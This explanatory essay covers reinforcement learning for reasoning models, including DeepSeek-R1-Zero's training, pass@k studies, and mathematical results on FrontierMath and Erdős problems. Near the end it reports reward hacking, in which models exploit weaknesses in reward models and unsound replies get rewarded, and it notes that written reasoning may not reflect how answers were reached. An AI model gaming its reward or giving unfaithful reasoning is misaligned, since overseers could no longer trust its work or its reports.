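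During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, then later favored variations that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn almost at once. It did not train on human games, so the skill of human players did not limit it. People supplied only the rules, a way of scoring finished games and the design of the program.

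### How a language model practises

Go is ideal for this kind of learning because a computer can play millions of games and determine the winner of each one. For language models, developers first relied on people's preferences between replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this approach with using tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass tests.

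*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training of a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from a model that had already learned to predict text, and each step of its further training went like this:

1. The software picks 32 questions, and the model writes 16 attempts at each. The sampling temperature is 1, so the attempts differ.
2. In each attempt, the model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer in a fixed format.
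3. A simple program compares the answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward for success.
4. The software compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. It then adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on a score called the advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

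The scores here assume that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and they leave out a separate reward for using the correct format.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success gets the strongest push. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the question.

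DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model discovered. Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average competitor's score. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

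### Time to think before replying

As training went on, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote more before answering, eventually thousands of tokens. It began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, and it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. When the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, its answers became much longer and its accuracy jumped.

A model that reasons before answering is no longer limited to the computation it gets for a single token. It can work at length and look back at what it has written, like an author who spends a month on a character's instant reply. If the software hides the reasoning, the character seems to the reader to know the answer immediately. Unlike an author, though, the model can't change the question to suit its answer.

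Training also lets a model answer quickly with some of the skill it gained through slow search. DeepMind trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and rated it with and without search. With search, at five seconds a move, its Elo rating was 5,185. The network alone, which played the move it ranked highest, was rated 3,055. The Elo formula predicts that the network would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program. But even without search, it was almost as strong as the AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 and searched ahead using 176 graphics processors.

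However, the written reasoning may not be how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether cutting the reasoning short changes the model's answer, and whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning. Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee a good result on either test. It doesn't make the reasoning readable either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, and when DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly.

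### New ability or better aim

A model could score higher because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now fails less often on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right.

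Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. Training raises its success on one problem to 90 per cent but lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 2 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained one will solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to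 42.5 per cent during training, while the number of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. The pattern was the same for programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard. They also tested distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions by a stronger one. This improved results for any number of attempts, so it seems a teacher can show a model methods that it doesn't find by practising.

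They conclude that current reinforcement learning keeps a model within the limits of its base model. Even if they are right, those limits are not the limits of the people who wrote the training text. A base model may be able to produce a proof that nobody has written, and reinforcement learning could make it succeed regularly where it once succeeded one time in a thousand. It is also generous to say that a model can already solve a problem if it needs hundreds of attempts, because somebody has to recognise the right answer and, as they acknowledge, even random typing would eventually produce it.

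Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the words that account for a trained model's improvement over its base model. The base model solved 10 per cent of 120 AIME problems on a single attempt, and the trained model solved 19.3 per cent. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about one token in 25 and raised the score to 18.4 per cent, which is nine tenths of the full gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, produced about a third of the gain.

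So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution, which supports Yue and colleagues, but it couldn't make the important choices itself. When the researchers used its own top choice at those points, the score reached only 14.7 per cent. Favouring whole solutions that the base model rates as likely, which is somewhat like lowering the temperature, brought no consistent gain on these problems. ChessFormer 1000 outplayed its teachers by voting, but the model trained by trial and checking seems to have learned something that a vote would not have given it.

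In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found that practice can extend what a model can solve if the problems are the right difficulty. They trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They counted a solution only if every step was right. Further practice on problems of that length made the models more reliable but didn't increase the number they could solve within 128 attempts. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 steps did increase that number, and it also helped with problems of 15 to 20 steps. The gains disappeared if the practice problems were too hard.

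The zero in the first row of the advantage table explains why difficulty matters. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model most needs to learn from the problems on which all its attempts fail. They gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then returned to ordinary practice. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, compared with a fall of 0.5 points from practice alone. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so this isn't evidence that models can go further alone. Cai and colleagues also cite research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

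In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models learned to combine two skills through reinforcement learning, but only after mastering each one separately. Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that this may not be enough, because small models that could reliably carry out every separate step still failed to improve if they never happened to produce a complete solution. A modest amount of training on complete solutions fixed this. Qu argues that we have to measure what the base model can do before we can say whether reinforcement learning creates ability. This view fits the evidence best, although the experiments behind it use small models and artificial tasks.

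The dispute is also partly about what counts as new. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem in 0.08 per cent of attempts, and even 256 attempts give it less than a one in five chance of solving it once. If practice raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem in 36 per cent of attempts. The model has learned no new steps, but it can now fairly easily solve a problem that was practically out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that practice on manageable parts lets a model build solutions that were absent from the base model.

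### Answers that nobody had

The clearest evidence of models' progress now comes from mathematics, but it doesn't show how much of their ability came from practice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model was trained both to predict text and with reinforcement learning, and the company doesn't say what each contributed.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems written by mathematicians, who know the answers. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, had reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved 6 of 48 problems in one comparison. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Unless that division has changed a great deal, access alone can't explain GPT-6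 Astra's score.

Somebody had solved each of these problems before any model did, so GPT-6 Astra can only match the best human on any one problem. It may well do better on the whole set than any single mathematician would, because the problems cover so many specialities, but this is a guess until a mathematician takes the same test.

To find out whether a model can go further, you need questions that nobody has answered. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 he considered especially difficult and interesting, all still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how five models tried to prove or disprove each one, with a single attempt, $300 and 72 hours per problem. They had to write the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check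 every step.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. The two solutions took 15 and 16 hours of working time. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought its total to five.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
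| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The five solutions cost over $220,000 once all the attempts are counted, and 172 attempts on other problems produced nothing. Companies often leave such failures out of their announcements. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by the same model in August, eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* complained that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

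By 29 October 2026, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 aren't directly comparable to the earlier 2, because they include work by anyone, with any budget and any number of failed attempts.

As far as Bloom knew, nobody had settled any of these problems before GPT-6 Astra did. Cunningham looked in 2023 for a model that had answered a question no human had answered, and couldn't find one. Astra's results don't show that no human could have solved these problems. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Mathematicians write such papers every year, so the quality of the model's work is that of a good mathematician.

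Even so, the proofs can contain ideas that people had missed. Quanta Magazine describes one solution that drew on an existing branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Related techniques solved other important problems within days.

### Where nothing can check the answer

Even in mathematics, a computer can't check everything that matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result is important. Formal checking can also be laborious. An OpenAI model's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages as a written proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

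For advice, essays or political strategy, there is often no correct answer to check a reply against, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies a judge would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that models learn to exploit the weaknesses of reward models, a problem known as reward hacking. For that reason, DeepSeek didn't use reward models for mathematics and programming. It used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training its main model.

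Suppose a model writes 16 replies to a question, and 4 of them are sound. The judge approves 90 per cent of the sound replies and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. On average, it approves 3.6 of each, so half of the rewards go to unsound replies. Further training makes this worse, because the model produces more of whatever kind of unsound reply gets past the judge. A wrong factorisation would not be rewarded in this way, however convincing it looked, because multiplying the factors would reveal the error.

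A model rewarded by a judge who can't check its answers is like a novelist whose readers can't check anything. When it plays a superhuman philosopher, it relies on its practice at sounding wise to that judge. The character may also be wise, but a high reward doesn't show that it is.

Skill at checkable problems doesn't automatically carry over to other subjects. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which practised only on problems with checkable answers, remained limited at writing and answering general questions.

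Some plans can be tested by carrying them out, but the test is slow. A health service reform may take ten years to show results, and nobody can run 15 other versions in the same country at the same time to see which works best. If you ask a model for a speech that a superintelligence uses to win over a hostile council, a judge can pick the most impressive of 16 drafts but can't test them on the council, because it doesn't exist.
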